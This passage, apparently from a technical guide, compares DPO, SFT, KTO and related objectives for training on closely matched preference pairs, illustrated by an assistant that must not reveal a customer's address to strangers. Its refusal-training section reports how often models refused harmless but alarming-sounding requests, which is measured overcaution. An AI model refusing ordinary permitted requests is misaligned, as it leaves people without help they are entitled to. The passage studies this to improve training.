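| Unacceptable | "Thanks for getting in touch. The address on this account is 14 Mill Lane, and I can pass a message to the customer. Would you like me to do that?" |

As in Moral Stories, both responses now serve the stranger's legitimate goal, which is to reach the customer. Two cues remain, however. Only the acceptable response contains "can't", and only the unacceptable one contains a street name. A second pair puts both cues on both sides:

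| Side | Response |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | "I can't give out the address on this account, but you can write to our office at 20 Station Road." |
| Unacceptable | "I can't give out the full address on this account, but you can find the customer on Mill Lane." |

A model can't distinguish these two actions by accepting anything phrased as a refusal or rejecting anything with a street name. The pair also shows that revealing part of the address breaks the norm.

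Both pairs still concern only strangers. To cover the customer, the developer can reuse the first pair's responses with a message from the verified account holder and reverse the preference. The developer would first have to replace the offer to pass a message to the customer, since it makes no sense when the customer is asking. Both responses would need an offer that suits either sender, such as help with a bill.

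## Choosing a training objective for closely matched pairs

The two sides of a good action pair share most of their words, and training objectives treat shared words very differently. To see how, it helps to split a response into tokens. A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of a response is a sum, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as

$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

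Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the response.

### What happens to the shared words

SFT on the acceptable response raises every term in this sum. In the repaired pair for the electricity company, the acceptable response opens with "Thanks for getting in touch", declines to give out the address, and ends with "Would you like me to do that?" SFT trains the greeting and the closing question along with the refusal, and it pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. Many of those tokens would fit equally well in a response that disclosed the address.

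DPO subtracts one response's log-probability from the other's. Let $k$ be the position of the first token that differs. Before $k$, the two responses have the same tokens in the same context, so their terms are equal and cancel:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) = \sum_{t\ge k} \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t\ge k} \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x, y_{l,<t})$$

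The reference model's terms cancel in the same way, so the greeting contributes nothing to the DPO loss or its gradient. Learning starts where one response continues with "I can't" and the other with "The address".

This focus is useful, but *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that DPO does not directly raise the probability of shared tokens that the model is unlikely to produce. If the assistant rarely opens with this greeting, DPO teaches it what to do after the greeting without making the greeting more common. Developers can avoid this by running SFT first or building pairs from the assistant's own responses.

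Words that appear in both responses still affect the DPO loss if they come after the first difference, because their contexts differ. For example, when "Would you like me to do that?" follows a refusal in one response and a disclosure in the other, DPO makes the question more likely in one context and less likely in the other. If the model represents the two contexts similarly, these updates work against each other.

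*Marco-o1 v2* (2025) trains on reasoning paths that branch from a common start, and masks the shared opening out of the loss. Those tokens already cancel out in plain DPO, so a mask matters only for objectives that weight the two responses differently, including several of the remedies below.

### How the acceptable response can lose probability

The main risk of training on closely matched pairs is likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less probable during training. The DPO loss allows this, and it can happen in a model with only three possible outputs.

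Suppose a model can answer a question with "No", "Never" or "Yes", and a developer trains it to prefer "No" to "Never". The model turns the question into a hidden state, here two numbers that start at $(0,0)$ and that training can change freely. Each answer has a fixed vector. The model scores an answer by multiplying the matching numbers in its vector and the hidden state and adding the results (the inner product). Each answer's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. All three scores start at zero, so each answer starts with a probability of one third.

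DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen vector minus the rejected one, which is $(1,0)-(2,0)=(-1,0)$. A step of 0.5 takes it to $(-0.5,0)$.

| Output | Vector | Score after the DPO step | Probability before | After the DPO step | After an SFT step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| "Never" (rejected) | (2, 0) | −1.0 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
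| "Yes" | (−1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

The log-probability gap between "No" and "Never" grew from 0 to 0.5, so the DPO loss fell. But the probability of "No" fell by almost a third, and that of "Yes" nearly doubled. Moving away from "Never" also meant moving away from "No", because their vectors point the same way. The last column shows an SFT step of the same size, which follows the gradient of the log-probability of "No". SFT avoids displacement here because it raises the probability of "No" slightly, but it raises that of the rejected answer, "Never", more.

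The example is deliberately severe because the three vectors lie on one line with "No" in the middle, so no hidden state could give "No" a probability above 0.35. Real models have thousands of dimensions, and training changes the output vectors too. If the vector for "No" were $(1,2)$, the same DPO step would give "No" 0.69, "Never" 0.06 and "Yes" 0.25. In general, the step changes the chosen output's score by $0.5(\lVert c \rVert^2 - c \cdot r)$, where $c$ is the chosen output's vector and $r$ is the rejected output's. The difference in parentheses is −1 in the first case and 3 in the second.

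Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, observed the same pattern in language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters when they ran DPO on one prompt at a time with one-token responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" replaced it. This kind of displacement is harmless, but Razin and colleagues call displacement catastrophic when the probability goes to responses with a very different meaning.

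These experiments show that displacement can occur without long responses, interactions between training examples or an SFT stage before DPO, which earlier work had proposed as causes. Interactions can still make it worse. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025), one DPO step on a single pair worked as intended, but a step on a whole set of pairs lowered the probability of many chosen responses. A trial on one pair can therefore miss displacement that would occur when training on the full set.

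Razin and colleagues show that displacement gets worse when the response chosen for one prompt is the rejected response for another. A developer creates this overlap by using the same two responses for both situations in a pair and reversing the preference. The reversal is still worth including because it stops the model from ignoring who is asking, but such data needs closer monitoring.

### Which close pairs cause displacement

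Pal and colleagues, in *Smaug* (2024), linked displacement to pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few edits would turn one response into the other. If edit distance were the cause, minimal pairs would be among the worst possible data for DPO. Their remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was at the start. With $h_w$ and $h_l$ again standing for the changes in the two log-probabilities, the loss that Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, give is

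$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_w - h_l - \lambda \max(0, -h_w)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier case, the refusal becomes half as likely and the disclosure an eighth as likely. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63, but the DPO-Positive loss with $\lambda=2.5$ rises to 0.71. While the penalty is active, the chosen response has a weight of $1+\lambda$ and the rejected one a weight of 1, so their effects on the shared opening no longer cancel, and training pushes the opening's probability back up.

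DPO-Positive has been practical at a moderate scale. In *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025) used it to train a Polish model on 72,000 preference pairs, with $\beta=0.05$ and $\lambda=2.5$. They wanted to teach a preferred style, not safety. Their formula puts the penalty outside the multiplication by $\beta$, which makes the same $\lambda$ 20 times as strong as it would be inside, so anyone copying these settings should check which version their software uses.

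Cho and colleagues object that DPO-Positive can still reach its lowest loss by driving the rejected response's probability toward zero without raising the chosen response's probability much. This happened for one prompt in a toy experiment. But when they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model, DPO-Positive raised the probability of chosen responses, lowered that of rejected ones, and kept the model close to the reference model.

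Razin and colleagues tested whether edit distance really predicts displacement. They compared it with their own measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $s_w$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $s_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

$$\text{CHES} = s_w\cdot s_l - \lVert s_w\rVert^2$$

This score has the same form as the calculation in the three-output example, but with the sign reversed, so a high score is a warning. It depends on the model as well as the text, and computing it takes one pass through the data without training.

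The researchers ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by each measure, took groups of 512 pairs at five points in each ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. The higher a group's CHES score, the more the likelihood of its chosen responses fell, without exception, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. When the pairs were grouped by edit distance, the chosen responses became more likely in almost every group, and the few declines were small.

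This is encouraging for minimal pairs, because pairs that differed by few edits did not tend to cause much displacement. The evidence is limited, though, because UltraFeedback's responses come from different models and were not written as minimal edits of each other. The high-scoring pairs also tended to have longer rejected than chosen responses. Hidden states from current models mostly point in similar directions, so extra tokens in the rejected response raise the score. Razin and colleagues correct for this by dividing each sum of hidden states by the number of tokens.

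### Safety training that lowered refusals

The same researchers showed how displacement can affect a norm. They took two models that already refused most harmful requests, sampled two responses to each request in a set of harmful ones, and had a judge model label which responses were refusals. They preferred refusals to non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose when both responses had the same label. They then ran DPO on these pairs without any helpfulness data.

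| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These figures are for the training requests, and refusals fell by similar amounts on the test requests. More than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, so DPO mostly reduced the probability of refusals in general, as it did with "No" and "Never", and compliance became more common.

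Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more brought the problem back. Adding an SFT term to the loss on all the data also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower scores than pairs with two responses of the same type. When the researchers trained only on pairs with two refusals, or only on pairs with two non-refusals, refusal rates fell about as much as with the full dataset. The experiment is therefore mainly a reason for caution about pairs in which both responses are on the same side of the norm. This is consistent with Guan and colleagues' finding that safety training works better on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. The experiment provides much less evidence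 about a carefully edited pair in which one response protects the address and the other reveals it. A developer can first remove same-side pairs, which requires only labels, then use CHES to rank the rest.

Filtering can waste work when people have written the pairs by hand. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* that it also discards useful comparisons. Their method, ComPO, uses ordinary preference training for clear pairs and a different procedure for pairs whose two responses are about equally likely under the reference model. This second procedure makes small random changes to the model and checks whether each one makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then moves the model in a direction that combines the results. ComPO improved on existing methods in tests on several model families, but it needs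 many trial changes, and the practical version changes only the output layer.

### Remedies in the loss and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to add an SFT term for the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

For close pairs, this also helps by training the shared opening. The SFT weight $\alpha$ is hard to choose, though. Cho and colleagues show that the total push on the chosen response is $\beta\,\sigma(\beta[h_l-h_w])+\alpha$. With the common settings $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, the SFT part is at least 10 times the DPO part, and its share grows as DPO separates the two responses. In a long run on a small dataset, this objective pushed the chosen responses toward a probability of 100% and moved the model far from the reference. Their analysis of the loss suggests that an $\alpha$ of 0.1 or less would not fix DPO's weakness.

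Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO, which replaces the rejected response's current probability in the loss with a weighted average of its current and starting probabilities. With equal weights, the average can't fall below half the starting value, so lowering the rejected response's probability further soon does little to reduce the loss. They prove that in training on one pair with equal weights, the chosen response keeps at least half its starting probability if the loss falls at every step.

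They compared the methods on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Objective | IFEval, 0.5 billion parameters | IFEval, 7 billion | GSM8K, 0.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO came first each time, but the differences are small and each result comes from a single run.

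In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply DPO's term for the rejected response by a factor slightly below one. They prove that this leaves the chosen response more likely than a DPO step would when the two responses' gradients point in similar directions, as they did for 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs. The drawback is usually a smaller gap between the responses. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, a Llama model scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.74 with a factor of 0.9, and 6.12 with a factor of 0.5. A factor of 1.05 made the model produce unreadable text.

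DPO-Shift had a much smaller effect in a later comparison in *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026). That paper's method, Gate-DPO, also weakens the rejected response's term, but separately for each pair and only once that response has become very unlikely. Cal-DPO, also in the comparison, trains toward a fixed target instead of an ever larger gap. The table gives changes in log-probability for a model with 410 million parameters.

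| Objective | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen response | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

A change of −11.90 in log-probability means the chosen response became about 150,000 times less likely. A developer who looked only at the gap would have ranked DPO-Shift first and DPO second, although both did great damage elsewhere. But Gate-DPO's cutoff needs tuning. When Mouiche and Bahi applied one version after a longer SFT stage, the gate barely activated, and the chosen response's log-probability still fell by 5.42.

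Another approach is to replace the penalty that keeps the model close to the reference. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) writes this penalty as a function of $t$, the ratio of a response's current probability to its starting one. DPO corresponds to $t\log t$, which is smallest at $t\approx 0.37$, so the penalty is lowest for responses that have lost almost two thirds of their probability. The paper proves that a function that is lowest at a value of $t$ below 1 can lead to displacement, and it proposes $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t=1$. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, replaces DPO's $\log t$ with $(\log t)/t$.

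They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the untrained model.

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided the damage but barely improved on the untrained model. The researchers used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO. Chosen responses still became less likely on average, though by less than with DPO. Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown their condition to be sufficient, and a calculation suggests why it might not be. With $\beta=0.1$, SquaredPO's loss is 0.61 if the refusal's probability doubles and the disclosure's halves, but 0.20 if the refusal's halves and the disclosure's falls to an eighth, so the loss is still lower in the case where the refusal becomes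 less likely.

Token-level methods may suit minimal pairs best, because most tokens in the unacceptable response are fine. *GAW-PO* (2026) gives each rejected token a weight between 0 and 1, which is lower if penalizing the token is likely to interfere with the preferred behavior. In the electricity company's pair, that could mean fully penalizing "14 Mill Lane" and barely penalizing the offer to pass on a message.

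### Matching the objective to the pair

None of these experiments used minimally edited pairs about a norm, so choosing an objective for such pairs still takes judgment. Good logging reduces the harm from a wrong choice. The developer should record the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately, along with those of the shared opening and a few fixed responses outside the pair. For the electricity company, the fixed responses could include other ways of revealing the address. A fall in the chosen response's log-probability is not always harmful, since a paraphrase may have replaced that response, so the developer should also sample responses during training and count violations.

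Chosen-response likelihoods and violation rates are worth checking after the first pass through the data. In Pipano and colleagues' DPO run, 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass became still less likely in every later pass. If chosen responses are becoming less likely and violations are rising by then, more training on the same pairs is unlikely to help.

| Training pair | Objective to try first | What to log |
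|---|---|---|
| Situation pair with one acceptable response for each side | SFT on both sides | Log-probability of each response in its own situation and in the other one |
| Situation pair with the same two responses and the preference reversed | SFT on both acceptable responses, then DPO with an SFT term | Chosen and rejected log-probabilities, separately for each situation |
| Action pair with one response on each side of the norm and most words shared | DPO with an SFT term, DPO-Positive or Bounded-DPO | Chosen, rejected and shared-opening log-probabilities; rate of violations in sampled responses |
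| Action pair with both responses on the same side of the norm | None; leave it out of training on the norm | If it stays in, the log-probability of responses on the other side of the norm |
| Action pair whose responses differ in many irrelevant ways | SFT on the acceptable response, or DPO after rewriting the pair | Chosen log-probability; length and style of sampled responses |

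## Comparing pairs with demonstrations drawn from the same data

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared pairs with demonstrations by using the same chosen responses for DPO and SFT. They found that the better method depended on where the responses came from. Two other studies suggest why, although they seem at first to contradict each other.

### Good examples that are worse than the model

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn from examples worse than its own answers. They removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. The two Llama models they trained were rated 1103 and 1176, so even the chosen responses came from weaker models. The averages below cover eight benchmarks.

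| Training | Llama-3.2-3B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 | 78.2 | 24.9 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 | 59.9 | 8.9 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 | 81.1 | 26.3 |

Imitating responses from weaker models lowered scores substantially, while DPO with the same responses as the chosen ones raised scores by 1.2 and 0.6 points. Geng and colleagues conclude that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when both are worse than what it would write itself.

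Part of the damage may come from the training settings. The lowest learning rate tried for SFT was higher than the highest one tried for DPO, so SFT had more opportunity to change the models. The learning-rate ranges overlapped in a later experiment, in which Llama-3.1-8B trained on its own answers to 50,000 prompts. SFT on those answers lowered its average to 62.7. DPO that preferred them to the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family raised the average to 64.3, and DPO with the preference reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain therefore depended on which model's answers DPO was trained to prefer.

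### A direction without a stopping point

The study's clearest experiment uses a feature that a program can count, the number of bold headings in a response. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-3B prompts that ended with a request for bold headings, and its normal responses averaged 5.9 headings. They then had it write answers with an exact number of headings and collected 16,384 training examples.

| Training | Average headings afterwards |
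|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with nine headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with three | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with two | 2.9 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to a different answer with three | 6.1 |

The model trained on pairs that preferred three headings over two produced 81 headings, though no answer in those pairs had more than three. In one sample it put almost every word in bold. SFT also overshot when the example answers had nine headings, but when they had two or three, it moved the model toward that number.

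A simplified model shows why nothing keeps the number at three. Suppose training can only change the log-probability of an answer by an amount $a$ for each heading. The difference between the changes for three headings and two is then $a$, so the DPO loss on the pair is

$$\log(1+e^{-\beta a})$$

This keeps falling as $a$ grows. An answer with 20 headings gains $17a$ more than the answer with three, so with $a=1$ its odds relative to the three-heading answer rise about 24 million-fold. Adding pairs that prefer three headings to four would make $a=0$ the best setting, as with the reward model that ignored the sender. The model could then improve only by learning something specific to three headings.

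A pair about a norm also teaches a model which way to change its behavior, but not how far. Suppose a customer asks the electricity company's assistant for the address on the account. The preferred response gives only the address, and the rejected one adds the phone number and payment history. The pair fits "share only what the customer asked for", but it also fits "share less". An assistant that learns the second rule may start giving just the name of the town. A second pair that prefers the full address to the town sets the other limit. When the choice is between sharing and declining, the limit can be set with a pair from a matching situation where the preference is reversed. A demonstration shows how far to go, which is another reason to add an SFT term to DPO.

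The mathematical analysis by Geng and colleagues has the same feature. It describes a student and two teachers as simple classifiers, each with a direction in a space of many dimensions. A classifier is more accurate the closer its direction is to the correct one. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it along the line

$$\theta(\lambda) = \theta_0 + \lambda\,(\theta_c - \theta_r)$$

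Here $\theta_0$ is the student's starting direction, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the directions of the better and worse teachers, and $\lambda$ grows with training. The difference $\theta_c-\theta_r$ points partly toward the correct direction because the better teacher is closer to it. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student when there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

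However, training on pairs has to stop in time. If all three directions have length one and the classifiers' errors are unrelated, the student's accuracy peaks at 80.2% and then falls toward 57%, below either teacher. A student that imitated the better teacher would reach 81.8% before eventually ending at 70%, so this analysis shows how pairs can help but doesn't explain why imitation hurt the Llama models.

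Training on pairs can also change a model in unintended ways. In their largest experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu 3 SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average on 11 general benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, about the same as the 63.0 it reached with Tülu's official preference data, which was built using much stronger models. But its average score for resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The larger Qwen model was easier to jailbreak than the smaller one, so the researchers suspect that preferring its answers made Tülu easier to jailbreak too. The official data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the training prompts may be partly responsible.

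### Good examples that are better than the model

Pan and colleagues started from the same Tülu model but used good examples that were mostly better than its own answers. For each prompt they collected five responses, which a reward model ranked from best to worst. They then varied one side of the pair at a time. Before this training, the model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval. These are the scores after DPO on UltraFeedback prompts:

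| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Changing the rejected response moved the score by at most 2.9 points when the chosen response was always the best one, while changing the chosen response moved it by 10.7 points when the rejected response was always the worst. The gap was smaller across all five benchmarks in the study, where the same changes moved the average by 2.3 and 4.4 points.

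Improving the chosen responses also widens the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. When they widened the gap but kept the chosen responses identical, AlpacaEval scores rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. When they improved the chosen responses and kept the gap about the same, scores rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

They also compared DPO directly with SFT. Both methods used the best responses as good examples, and DPO took its rejected responses from the model as it trained. On UltraFeedback prompts, SFT scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval and DPO scored 37.6, so SFT alone achieved 93% of DPO's improvement. On Open Assistant 2 prompts, SFT scored 18.7 and DPO scored 19.0. The methods differed by less than a point on each of the other four benchmarks.

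### Why the rejected responses can cancel out

Pan and colleagues prove that DPO of this kind is almost the same as SFT. When training starts, the model equals the reference model, and the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]\Big)$$

If the rejected responses are random samples from the model, their term is zero on average:

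$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = 0$$

The last step holds because the probabilities always sum to one. Pushing down every response in proportion to how often the model gives it has no overall effect, and all that remains is the SFT gradient multiplied by $\beta/2$. Later in training, the two models differ, and the theorem gives

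$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

where $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model has moved from the reference. So DPO becomes SFT with a penalty for drifting. The theorem assumes that:

- $\beta$ is small
- the chosen responses come from a fixed source
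- the rejected responses always come from the current model
- the two responses to a prompt are independent of each other

Pairs about a norm usually break the last two assumptions. A minimal edit depends on the response it came from, and a fixed dataset stops representing the model once training changes it. A more important difference is that developers don't reject random samples. They reject violations. Let $V$ be the set of responses that violate the norm. The same reasoning then gives

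$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\,\big|\,y_l\in V\big] = \nabla\log\pi_\theta(V\mid x)$$

The rejected term no longer disappears, and on average it lowers the total probability of breaking the norm, which SFT does only indirectly. This requires many rejected samples that represent the model's real violations. With only a few, the model may just learn to avoid their particular wording.

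### Whether the model already behaves that well

The two studies' results are consistent once we consider whether the good examples are better than what the model already produces. Geng and colleagues tested this by training Tülu on responses from Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. SFT helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than Tülu, and it helped more as that model got stronger. DPO helped even when the chosen responses came from a model weaker than Tülu. Tülu had already been trained with SFT on strong responses, so it may have had less to gain from more SFT.

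Geng and colleagues found that DPO gained little from better chosen responses once these matched the model's own level, whereas Pan and colleagues found large gains from better chosen responses. The benchmarks could explain some of this disagreement, since Pan and colleagues' largest differences were on AlpacaEval. Pan and colleagues also consider it unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than its chosen responses, but the heading experiment is a counterexample, at least for a feature that a model can produce more of.

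Very strong responses can cause problems for DPO too. Tülu got worse when Geng and colleagues trained it to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers over the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model's. The probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers fell, and the researchers suggest that DPO was suppressing answers that were better than Tülu's own.

Before choosing a method, a developer should therefore measure how often the model already follows the norm. If the electricity company's assistant gives strangers the address 40% of the time, demonstrations of declining show it something new, and SFT may fix most of the problem. If it gives out the address only 2% of the time, most of its responses are already as acceptable as the demonstrations. More demonstrations would then mainly teach it how to word a refusal, while pairs with a disclosure as the rejected response would train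 it against the remaining 2%. This is an extrapolation from general benchmarks, where answers vary in quality instead of simply following or breaking a rule.

### Evidence from refusals and other norms

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of teaching models to refuse harmful requests. The first was plain SFT. The second was SFT on responses that reason about whether the request is safe before answering. The third was odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which adds a term to the SFT loss that favors the chosen response over the rejected one. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against each model on two tests and the percentage of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that each model refused.

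| Model | Training | WildJailbreak attacks | StrongREJECT attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| | SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| | SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
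| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| | SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO did better than plain SFT on all three measures in all three models. SFT with reasoning let more attacks succeed than ORPO did, but it refused far fewer harmless requests on Gemma and somewhat fewer on Qwen. On Gemma, it cut the success rate of StrongREJECT attacks from 72.1% to 7.9% with almost no over-refusal, and its training used no rejected responses. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' finding that Claude learned more from good responses that included explanations.

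The training data make it hard to attribute ORPO's results to the rejected responses. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset, BeaverTails. ORPO trains on pairs, so the researchers matched those 4,000 prompts against the original BeaverTails dataset and got 11,179 training prompts. Safety prompts made up a fifth of the SFT data and apparently all of the ORPO data, and that larger share could have strengthened refusals with any training method.

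To examine how the models represent refusal, Nguyen and colleagues also computed a "refusal direction" for each one, the average difference between its internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, the directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from SFT with reasoning. Adding reasons therefore changed the refusal direction more than adding rejected responses did, even though ORPO stopped more attacks.

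The closest comparison on norms more generally is *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), which tested curated SFT data and curated preference pairs. A model trained on both significantly outperformed the baseline. It won 28.0% of comparisons against a model trained only on the SFT data, and both models failed in 14.7%. All three assessors leaned toward the model trained on both, but its lead was statistically inconclusive. Because the study added pairs to demonstrations, it doesn't show the effect of replacing demonstrations with pairs. No published study appears to have compared matched pairs with the same number of demonstrations on a norm while holding the rest of the training constant.

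### Negative examples without pairs

Several things usually change when a researcher replaces demonstrations with pairs:

- Each pair contains about twice as much response text as a demonstration.
- The loss is different. DPO discourages drift from the reference model, while ordinary SFT has no such restraint.
- The chosen responses are often better than the demonstrations, unless the researcher deliberately reuses them.
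- The model sees unacceptable responses, which could help even if they were not matched with acceptable ones.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, offer a way to test the last possibility. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses. It needs only single responses with a label of desirable or undesirable. With $h_\theta$ again measuring how much a response's log-probability has changed, the loss on one example is

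$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(h_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-h_\theta(x,y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each kind of example counts. The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the model has drifted overall. A desirable response lowers the loss only if it gains more than $z_0$, so making all the training responses more likely doesn't help much.

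In one experiment, the researchers kept only one response to each UltraFeedback prompt, so the data contained no pairs. They started from an SFT version of Mistral-7B and tested it on GSM8K, on BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning problems) and on MMLU.

| Training | Responses per prompt | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 |
| DPO | 2 | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 |
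| KTO | 2 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 |
| KTO | 1 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 |

KTO without pairs used half as many responses as DPO and did better on two of the three tests. In another experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable responses, which left most undesirable ones without a partner. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model still did better with KTO than with DPO, so negative examples can be useful without pairing.

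Pairing may still be useful despite these results. Removing one response per prompt lowered KTO's GSM8K score by 3.5 points, which could be due to the lost pairing or to having half the data. UltraFeedback's responses also differ in so many ways that separating them may lose little. Separating minimal pairs could lose more. If both sides are in the same batch with equal weights, KTO's first update points in the same direction as DPO's, and the effects on the shared greeting, "Thanks for getting in touch", cancel out. Without the acceptable side, the update makes both the greeting and the disclosure less likely.

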